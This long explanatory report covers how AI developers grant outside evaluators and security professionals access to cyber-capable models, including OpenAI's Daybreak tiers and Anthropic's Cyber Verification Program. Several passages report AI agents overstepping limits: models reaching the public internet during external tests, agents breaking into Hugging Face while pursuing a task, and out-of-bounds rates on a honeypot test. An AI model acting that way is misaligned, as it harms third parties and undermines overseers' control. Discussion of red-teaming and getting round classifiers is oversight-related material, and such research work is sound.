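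*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before a tester publishes them. This is reasonable when a tester's report describes a working way around a safeguard, since attackers could use it immediately. But a delay without a deadline can have the same effect as a ban on publishing. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, therefore calls for a time-limited redaction process that developers could use only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.

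### Researchers without a contract

Most researchers have no such agreement and test models as ordinary customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have run researcher access programmes that give selected applicants free API credit. The credit lowers the cost of a study but does not by itself change the terms of use. Several developers also run bug bounty programmes, which pay people who report security faults.

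Terms of use typically forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, but researchers have to make such attempts to test whether the safeguards work. Because they send the same prompts an attacker would, the developer's automated systems may suspend their accounts, which can end a study halfway through.

Legal risk is harder to estimate. In the United States, researchers worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts the breaking of digital locks. The US Copyright Office concluded that Section 1201 does not apply to several common methods of testing AI models. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says this helps researchers by giving them an argument to use if a company threatens to sue. It also cautions that the Office granted no exemption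 and that other methods may still violate Section 1201 or anti-hacking laws.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) credits Longpre and colleagues with calling in 2024 for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. They wanted a legal part to protect researchers from lawsuits and a technical part to protect their accounts. Both are necessary, because a company that has promised not to sue can still cut off a critic's access. To reduce the developer's control over who qualifies, they suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could help select researchers, or that someone independent could review suspensions.

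The protections that companies offered at the time mostly covered security research, such as finding a way to steal another user's data, but not safety research, such as showing that a model gives dangerous advice. An essay on the proposal, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, adds that Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher could not know in advance whether the promise would apply to an embarrassing discovery. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

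In 2025 Longpre and colleagues also proposed coordinated reporting of flaws. Researchers would submit standard reports under published rules, and a shared system would send each report to every company the flaw might affect. Software firms have long had similar arrangements for security flaws. AI developers particularly need them because an attack on one company's model often works on others, so a private report to one developer leaves the rest exposed.

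HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A company that adopts it authorises testing whose main purpose is to make the AI system or its users safer. HackerOne's policy text lists conduct that may not qualify, including demanding payment before revealing a flaw, taking sensitive data and copying the system to build a competitor. The authorisation does not bind third parties, which is a serious limitation for products that run on another company's model, since the model's owner could still object. CyberScoop compares the framework with a US Justice Department policy, then four years old, against charging good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That policy applies to prosecutors, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account. It is unclear how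 many leading AI developers have adopted HackerOne's terms.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, evaluate these models. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

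After release, signatories also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and publish their criteria for selecting applicants. Under a form of safe harbour in the code, signatories may not retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for their tests or findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and they must follow the signatory's disclosure procedure, which normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

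These terms are better for evaluators than OpenAI's published clauses, which set no deadline for approval. But they protect only the evaluators whom a signatory admits, and the code leaves much of what counts as adequate access undefined. The AI Office, which oversees the code, has held a workshop on who should count as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the resulting report.

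### Who chooses the examiners

Developers have good reasons to be selective. An outsider with deep access could leak trade secrets or let someone steal a version of the model with few safeguards. Tests can also go wrong. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet and gone beyond the intended boundaries during outside cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. This happened even in a test belonging to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with expert staff.

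Some work also needs computing power and expertise that few outsiders have. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to behave as harmfully as possible to find out how dangerous they could become. It asked outside assessors to review this experiment rather than repeat it, and changed its method in response to some of their advice. Such a review can catch mistakes in a study, but the assessors still depend on the developer's data.

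The Federation of American Scientists objects in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors that companies select. This is an overstatement, since governments also test models, but it fairly describes SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5. The Federation wants an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

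OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. An evaluator may still feel pressure to please OpenAI, for fear of not being invited back after a harsh report. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this pressure, although he illustrates it with an invented example. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he objects that the forum's members share funders and former staff with the AI industry. Such ties do not show that any particular finding is wrong, but they make it more important that people without them can repeat the tests.

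Developers began to offer closer access in autumn 2026. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar pledge on 12 September. In its letter six days later, the forum asked for access equivalent to that of senior staff doing comparable work, protection from retaliation, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

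In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo Research writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control. Their access is limited to an agreed scope, but Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This improves on the 2025 clauses, which made the terms of the agreement confidential. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

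NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said the pilot fell far short of OpenAI's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but agrees that they do not have employee-level access. Bak-Coleman raises a different concern about Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which AEF-1's employment question lacks.

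## OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cybersecurity work

Security professionals who want to use OpenAI's models go through a standard application, because there are far too many of them for OpenAI to choose one at a time, as it can with outside evaluators. The application is part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of cybersecurity products, and leads to one of two tiers, Daybreak Blue or the more permissive Daybreak Red. The tiers govern security work outside Daybreak's plug-in for Codex, which scans code and prepares patches.

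### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started the programme on 5 February 2026 under the name Trusted Access for Cyber. It used classifiers with GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest cybersecurity model at the time, and expected them to interrupt some honest developers and security staff until they were tuned. Individuals could avoid some interruptions by verifying their identity, and teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invite-only group. OpenAI expected other providers to release models with similar abilities soon, some of them open-weight, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

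In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests and can also analyse compiled programs without their source code, which malware analysts rarely have. OpenAI promised to decide on access by "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, and to automate the process over time. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But it first released the new model to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, so it was still making some decisions about access itself.

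By 7 May OpenAI offered three levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates them with a publicly documented software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack. With trusted access, the same model wrote the attack and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the third level, would run the attack against a live target. OpenAI had trained this model mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. Defenders of critical infrastructure received it first.

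The Daybreak name came into use in May according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), or in June according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. On 10 August OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers and GPT-5.6-Cyber, loosening safeguards for approved customers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates from the leading models. Days before the launch, OpenAI had delayed the release of its stronger next model, Astra, to all customers because safety tests showed that it had reached critical hacking abilities.

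### What each tier changes

Blue is for defensive tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating incidents. Red is for simulated attacks and advanced research into vulnerabilities, where the work looks much like an attacker's. In late November 2026, OpenAI applied the rules in the table below. "Standard" means the safeguards that every customer gets, and "reduced" means fewer refusals.

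| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Standard | Reduced |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
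| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, after separate approval |

OpenAI used an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, to compare the tiers. The test's requests concern advanced offensive work, such as getting past a login, gaining higher privileges on a computer, or combining several exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

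Blue barely changes the figure because it removes only the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol and leaves the trained refusals in place. The model itself almost always refused these requests. To change the figure more, OpenAI had to train a different model, which it offers through Red. Security researchers had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing requests, and OpenAI responded by raising the figure from 57.3% to 95.0%.

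The 2.0% is a poor measure of Blue's value, however. Most of Blue's benefit should come from requests for ordinary defensive work that the filter would block but the model would answer, and OpenAI published no completion figure for those. It also did not publish the number of requests in the test, so the difference between 1.5% and 2.0% may be due to chance.

A completion rate measures willingness. It counts how often a model responds to a request, which does not establish that the resulting exploit works. OpenAI tested skill separately, and the ranking was less one-sided:

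- **ExploitGym**, in which an agent turns a known flaw into a working exploit: GPT-5.6-Cyber beat both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- **Finding unknown flaws and judging their severity:** GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue.
- **Finding flaws and reporting them:** GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI attributes to the latter's sometimes shorter and less detailed reports.
- **ExploitBench**, in which an agent develops a flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, into a full exploit: GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did best within the standard 300 turns. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600.

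With the same Blue access, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 98% of one set of advanced requests but performed best on ExploitBench, a difficult exploitation task. Its refusals apparently depend a good deal on how and where it is given a task, so the 2.0% completion rate is not an upper limit on what a Blue customer could obtain.

A 95.0% completion rate also makes the vetting more important. If someone steals the login of an approved penetration tester (a person paid to break into systems to find their weaknesses), OpenAI cannot rely on GPT-5.6-Cyber's refusals to stop the thief. Some safeguards remain under Red, but most of the protection has to come from account security, monitoring and the decision to approve the customer.

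### An individual's application

Suppose a freelance researcher looks for flaws in open-source software and keeps getting refusals. To apply for Blue, she must be at least 18 and live in a region where OpenAI offers Daybreak. She must also have a paid plan and secure her account before she can start the identity check.

To secure her account, she must enable Advanced Account Security, which requires two strong ways to sign in, at least one of them a physical security key. OpenAI accepts only keys with current certification under FIDO2, a standard for secure login, and only if the secret stored on the key cannot leave it. A passkey on her phone or in a password manager does not qualify. The requirement protects her account against someone who has tricked her into giving up a password or copied her files.

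OpenAI introduced this requirement in stages. From 1 June, it required individuals who used its most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security. In August it announced that every individual Daybreak account would need a hardware key from 1 September, which it later postponed by a month for existing members. A researcher who loses a key and has no other way to sign in can use a saved recovery key and wait 48 hours. If she loses all her sign-in methods and recovery keys, she may lose the account permanently, because support staff cannot bypass Advanced Account Security.

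The researcher then proves who she is, which in April involved a photo of a government-issued ID, processed by Persona, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI also considers the risk, her intended use and her ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. That last factor fits awkwardly with the objective criteria OpenAI had promised, because a well-known researcher will find it much easier to show a wider benefit than a beginner who can pass the same identity check.

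If OpenAI rejects her, support staff can neither override the decision nor explain the checks behind it. The verification system may let her try again, but she might not know what to correct. Detailed reasons would help honest applicants but also help impostors prepare a better application.

Approval gives her Blue and nothing higher. She also has to switch Daybreak on in Codex and choose a suitable model. GPT-6 Sol will refuse her requests less often, while GPT-6 Astra will respond much as it does to any other customer. A researcher whose employer manages her ChatGPT account cannot use this route with that account, because Advanced Account Security is unavailable there, so she depends on her employer to apply.

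### A company's application

A company, such as a bank with its own security team, goes through a longer application process. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) reported that companies applied in April through an OpenAI account representative. By late November, any employee could start an application inside OpenAI's products, but an administrator had to approve and submit it. One application covers the API, ChatGPT and Codex.

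OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, asks whether the applicant is a government body or works directly on behalf of one. The bank must also be willing to answer further questions before and after it gets access. Persona then checks the business, and OpenAI does its own review. A large contract with OpenAI does not guarantee approval.

OpenAI decides on the two tiers separately. If the bank's team mostly reviews code and responds to incidents, Blue should be enough. If the team also attacks the bank's own systems to test them, the bank can seek Red. It must then enforce single sign-on, which gives employees one company login for their work accounts. OpenAI had earlier required individuals to use a particular account setting, but organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on used a phishing-resistant method.

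The bank's administrator receives a welcome email when the access is ready to switch on. For employees who sign in through ChatGPT, the owner of the bank's workspace should switch it on only for a particular role, such as security analyst. For the API, an owner of the bank's API organisation, not just a project owner, must separately enable Daybreak for a named project. OpenAI does not allow it on the default project. Programs must then use a key from the named project and specify the correct tier in their requests. In both ChatGPT and the API, access can take 10 to 15 minutes to start working after it is switched on.

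If the bank also runs a customer chatbot on OpenAI's API, the separate project prevents the reduced refusals from applying to the chatbot. OpenAI recommends that the bank start with a small defensive task and name in advance who will run it and who will review it.

### Stricter entry for stronger models

The rules have tightened quickly across successive Sol models. A Blue customer gets reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6.1 Sol this applies only if the customer's organisation also has Red. On GPT-6.2 Sol, reduced refusals require Red approval, and the user must have Red enabled for the request. The same applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, so a customer with only Blue who switches to the newest models returns to the standard safeguards.

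OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, whose highest cybersecurity rating is Critical, followed by High. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber as High, and had limited Sol's first release at the US government's request. It rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not make all of its cybersecurity capabilities equally available.

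OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. An ordinary customer who never applied for special access can therefore end up with less than the standard access.

GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI released on 5 November, has the tightest entry rules. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* that it also has a Critical rating and that only a select group of Red customers received it at first. OpenAI planned to extend it to all Red customers over the following weeks, but in late November an organisation still needed separate approval for the model. By default, API requests must also come from an allowlist of network addresses that OpenAI has approved for that customer. This stops an outsider who has copied an API key from using it elsewhere,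 but it does not stop an intruder already inside the customer's network.

The model's results explain the caution. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of them previously unknown. An attacker who already had ordinary access to a machine could use such an exploit to take full control of it. Defenders can fix the flaws they know about, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has released fixes for many of the 81. But a criminal with the same model could look for flaws and keep them secret.

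GPT-6 Cyber may not be much more dangerous than Astra. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber does better on most cybersecurity tasks. Riley notes that the security firm Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's tests. If Irregular is right, a widely released model already has the underlying skill, and the extra vetting mostly controls who can use it with few refusals.

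Independent researchers have lost the most from the stricter rules. In April, OpenAI said it wanted advanced defensive capabilities to reach legitimate users "large and small". When it introduced the tiers in August, it described both as available to approved individuals and organisations. By late November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, although a few might hold it as an exception. Individual researchers therefore had no normal way to get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra or either GPT-6.2 model, however good their record.

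The restriction on Astra may be temporary. OpenAI has said it is working to bring reduced refusals on the model to Blue, and in November it widened early defensive testing of Astra through Blue to more organisations and individual researchers. It has not made a similar promise about GPT-6.2 Astra in its guidance to customers. If each new model starts under Red and reaches Blue later, individuals will usually use a model one generation behind the one available to large firms.

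### Conditions of use

OpenAI holds customers responsible for testing only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI can hardly verify this from their requests, which rarely prove who owns a server or what its owner agreed to.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits a researcher sets, partly in response to an incident in July, when AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing an assigned task. In ExploitGym Honeypot, OpenAI's test for this, a model works on a hard assignment surrounded by supporting services that are easy to break into but off limits. Without special safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did so in none of the observed runs.

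This greatly reduces a risk that customer screening cannot address, which is that an honest customer's model may attack the wrong system. It does much less against a dishonest customer, who can tell the model that the target is authorised. For GPT-5.6-Cyber and other models with reduced safeguards, OpenAI also encourages customers to use an automatic review in Codex that checks risky actions before they run, and to keep security work away from production systems and the open internet. It does not require all of these precautions for access.

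The ban on reselling or passing on access also stops customers from building Daybreak into their own products. OpenAI limits use to the customer's own authorised team and excludes "externally offered security services". This leaves it somewhat unclear whether consultancies can use Daybreak for client work, because the authorisation rule allows their staff to test other companies' systems, but they sell that testing as a service. A separate partner programme lets approved firms, such as Cisco and Cloudflare, integrate Daybreak's abilities into their products for customers.

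In the application form, OpenAI writes that its identification and use-case checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but that they meaningfully reduce the risk in combination with its other safeguards. OpenAI does not state, in the form or in its guidance to customers, how many applicants it rejects or how often it catches approved users misusing their access, so outsiders have little basis for judging how large the reduction is.

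Monitoring depends partly on what OpenAI can see. When it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, OpenAI warned that it might restrict permissive models for customers with zero data retention. It was especially concerned about customers who used its models through another company's platform, where it might know less about who was making a request and why. By late November, customers could use Blue and Red through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, but they still needed OpenAI's approval. The models available there were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber.

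The separate request for zero data retention must cover the specific API organisation and service the customer will use. A bank might request zero data retention because its security team will send the model details of unpatched flaws in the bank's systems, which would be valuable to a thief. OpenAI generally requires projects with zero data retention to set up an additional arrangement called Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

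## Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic first gave its strongest cybersecurity model only to organisations it had chosen. Other security teams could not apply for models of that class until six months later, when Anthropic was also selling the public a version with more safeguards.

### Selection by invitation

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, along with Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to look for flaws in their own software. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws during testing, across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it one evening for a way to run code on someone else's computer and had a working exploit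 the next morning. Anthropic kept the model off general sale because attackers could also use it to find and exploit flaws.

Project Glasswing had eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. About 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

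On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they had in common that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, which the first group had mostly lacked. Many were vendors whose code other organisations and governments rely on.

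Anthropic did not name the new members. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* cites sources saying that the group included the security firms Netskope and Rubrik. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access. The US cyberdefence agency, CISA, got full access only about two months after the launch. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, adds that the White House had not yet set clear rules for how the agency should use it.

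The selection criterion makes sense if access is scarce, because one repaired flaw in a widely used program protects everyone who installs the update. But it measures how much damage an attack on the organisation would do, not whether the organisation can keep a dangerous model secure or repair flaws quickly. It also favours large suppliers over their smaller competitors, so Anthropic could be accused of picking winners. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. It also expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so it could not keep expanding access by invitation for long.

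New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model, but the June announcement did not list them. The best published guide to them is the rules for Specialized Access, the tier to which Anthropic later moved Glasswing members. Those rules include the background checks, company-controlled devices and network limits that Anthropic requires for offensive work, plus a single company login and malware protection on every device. Anthropic may have asked for less in June, and it let existing members keep their earlier terms for the models they already used.

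### One model under two names

In its June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos generally, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Such safeguards would have to stop attackers while letting defenders work. Within ten days, however, customers were using Claude Fable 5, a public version of the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US export-control order then made both unavailable. Mythos returned to a small group of defenders later that month.

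Anthropic could release Fable to the public because the model's safety classifiers block dual-use cybersecurity work whether or not the user is honest. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls the safeguards on its public models conservative and says they block most cybersecurity work. Customers can still review their own code, fix known problems and sort security alerts. Mythos has fewer of these blocks, and Anthropic relies on vetting to keep it away from attackers.

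OpenAI had to train a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, that would answer most advanced offensive requests. Anthropic's arrangement is easier to maintain because Anthropic trains only one model and can change the classifiers separately. But a user who found a reliable way around Fable's classifiers would have access to much of the capability that vetted customers have.

Benchmark results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* show that the classifiers interfere little with most other work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. For cybersecurity, Anthropic gives only the Mythos scores, so readers cannot tell how much cybersecurity ability the classifiers remove.

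Anthropic also has to restrict its cheaper models. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Opus also did better at rediscovering known software flaws, by 81.3% to 78.3%. Anyone can buy Opus, so if Anthropic had restricted only the Mythos models, an attacker could have obtained a stronger model without vetting.

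Some customers can use the results of Mythos without using the model directly. In August, Anthropic connected Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code for flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. Claude Security customers cannot ask the model for an exploit. They receive a list of flaws, each with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested fix, and a person must approve each fix. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos into their own products on the same principle.

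This reaches far more defenders than invitations could. But it depends on customers scanning only code they own, because a list of flaws in someone else's program is useful to an attacker even without an exploit.

### The first application programme

Anthropic introduced real-time classifiers for cybersecurity requests with Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, and opened the first version of its Cyber Verification Program at about the same time. That version covered only Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides the blocked requests into two groups. High-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, has legitimate purposes and was unblocked for approved users. Prohibited work, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, is almost always malicious and stayed blocked for everyone.

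AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter written by one security researcher, describes the researcher's own application to the programme. The researcher was studying a worm that searched infected computers for logins to AI coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. When the researcher asked Claude Code to explain how the worm stole those logins, a classifier blocked the request and displayed a link to the programme. To apply, the researcher had to describe their defensive work and promise not to do anything on the prohibited list. They applied at noon, citing published articles about the worm, and were approved at 3:27 p.m. Claude Code then answered the same question in technical detail.

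The applicant's report is credible on the main points. It matches the rules Anthropic published, including a target of two business days for a decision. Another applicant posted the approval email, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which confirms that approval changes the safeguards for a particular account. The email limits the change to the uses described in the application and warns that monitoring will continue.

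But the AppSec Santa author reconstructed the blocked question from memory, so the two requests may have differed more than the author remembers. Anthropic gave approval in under four hours, which left little time for a deep investigation. The author concludes that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a named organisation. This is plausible but is a guess based on a handful of early approvals. Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and offered an appeal form.

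### Three tiers from October 2026

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing and the earlier programme into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. All three tiers include Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models, so they have included Mythos 5.2 since its release. The tiers differ in what work the safeguards permit. An individual researcher in the lowest tier can therefore use Anthropic's newest model with fewer blocks, whereas Daybreak's lower tier leaves the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models.

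| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Penetration testing firms, in-house and government red teams | Teams with authority to test critical systems, such as power grids |
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
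| Individuals | Yes | No | No |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), mass destruction of data, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, a rule attackers can avoid by not stating their intent. The September approval email also listed command-and-control infrastructure, the systems attackers use to direct machines they have broken into, as permanently blocked. The current list of examples does not mention it. Red teams often need such systems to imitate real attackers, so it is unclear how far permission to build offensive tools extends.

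Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. A security researcher who also works in biology would have to apply separately to the Life Sciences Verification Program.

**Defense Access** requires no documents beyond those for the standard application and identity or business check. Until 15 December 2026, members can still use API keys that expire within seven days. After that, they must use a phishing-resistant login method, and their programs must use the organisation's identity system to get short-lived credentials, which are usable for much less time if stolen.

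On Anthropic's Team plan for small organisations, approval gives every user access, and the administrator cannot limit it to security staff. Larger customers on the Enterprise plan can assign access to particular roles.

**Red Team Access** requires different evidence from different applicants. An established testing firm needs one piece of proof in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or recent credit for reporting a catalogued software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, advertise its testing services publicly, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and provide a document from recent client work. An in-house team must show that its employer has an established security programme, for example through an independent audit or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months.

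These rules let an honest small firm gain access, but not in its first year. They also make impersonation harder, since a criminal would have to keep up a plausible business for a year or take over an existing one. Individual researchers have no equivalent route, even with a strong record. The earlier programme's approval email said that basic penetration testing would no longer be blocked by default, but new applicants now need Red Team Access for authorised penetration tests. Bug bounty hunters can still apply for Defense Access and use it for their own research within a bounty programme's rules.

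**Specialized Access** is for teams that attack systems whose failure could endanger many people. Anthropic's examples are flight operating systems, power grids and the infrastructure for transfers between banks. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most such operators. Applicants must show they have authority to test these systems and explain which tasks they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government.

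Former Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for current models. Anthropic had chosen them because attacks on their code could do great damage, and many used Mythos mainly to scan their own software. A new applicant with the same needs would probably get Defense Access. Some organisations invited in April and June therefore still have more freedom than they could easily get by applying.

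### Review and refusal

Applicants for a higher tier get a lower one in the meantime if they qualify for it. Anyone Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence.

Anthropic explains its reasons for refusal more fully than OpenAI does, although only in general terms. In the October version of its guidance, Anthropic considers what the organisation does, whether anyone can verify it, and the laws where it operates. Anthropic is concerned that a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access. It is also concerned that a customer could pass the capability on, so it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. A company's location and clients can therefore count against it even if it has never misused anything.

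Security firms need additional approval for each service or product in which they use the programme for clients. In a managed service, the firm's own staff operate Claude and the client receives only finished work that the staff have checked. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. These rules are clearer than OpenAI's rule against externally offered security services, and they keep clients whom Anthropic never vetted from getting access through an approved firm.

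The caps on users serve a similar purpose. In the two higher tiers, a customer can add only members of the team named in its application. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator also counts towards the cap, and a customer that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it removes the extra users.

### Data retention

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the programme as an exchange in which security specialists accept closer surveillance to use Claude without its filters. This is accurate, except that some filters remain in every tier. For Mythos models, Anthropic keeps requests and answers for 30 days by default. Approved users may ask for exploits, so a single request reveals little, but 30 days of requests might show that a customer who claims to test its own network has been targeting a list of unrelated hospitals.

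Keeping a security team's source code and details of unrepaired flaws and clients' networks poses a considerable privacy risk, because Anthropic becomes a second place from which they can leak. A testing firm may also have promised its clients not to share such information. And some break-ins go unnoticed for much longer than 30 days, so the records may be gone by the time a victim reports one.

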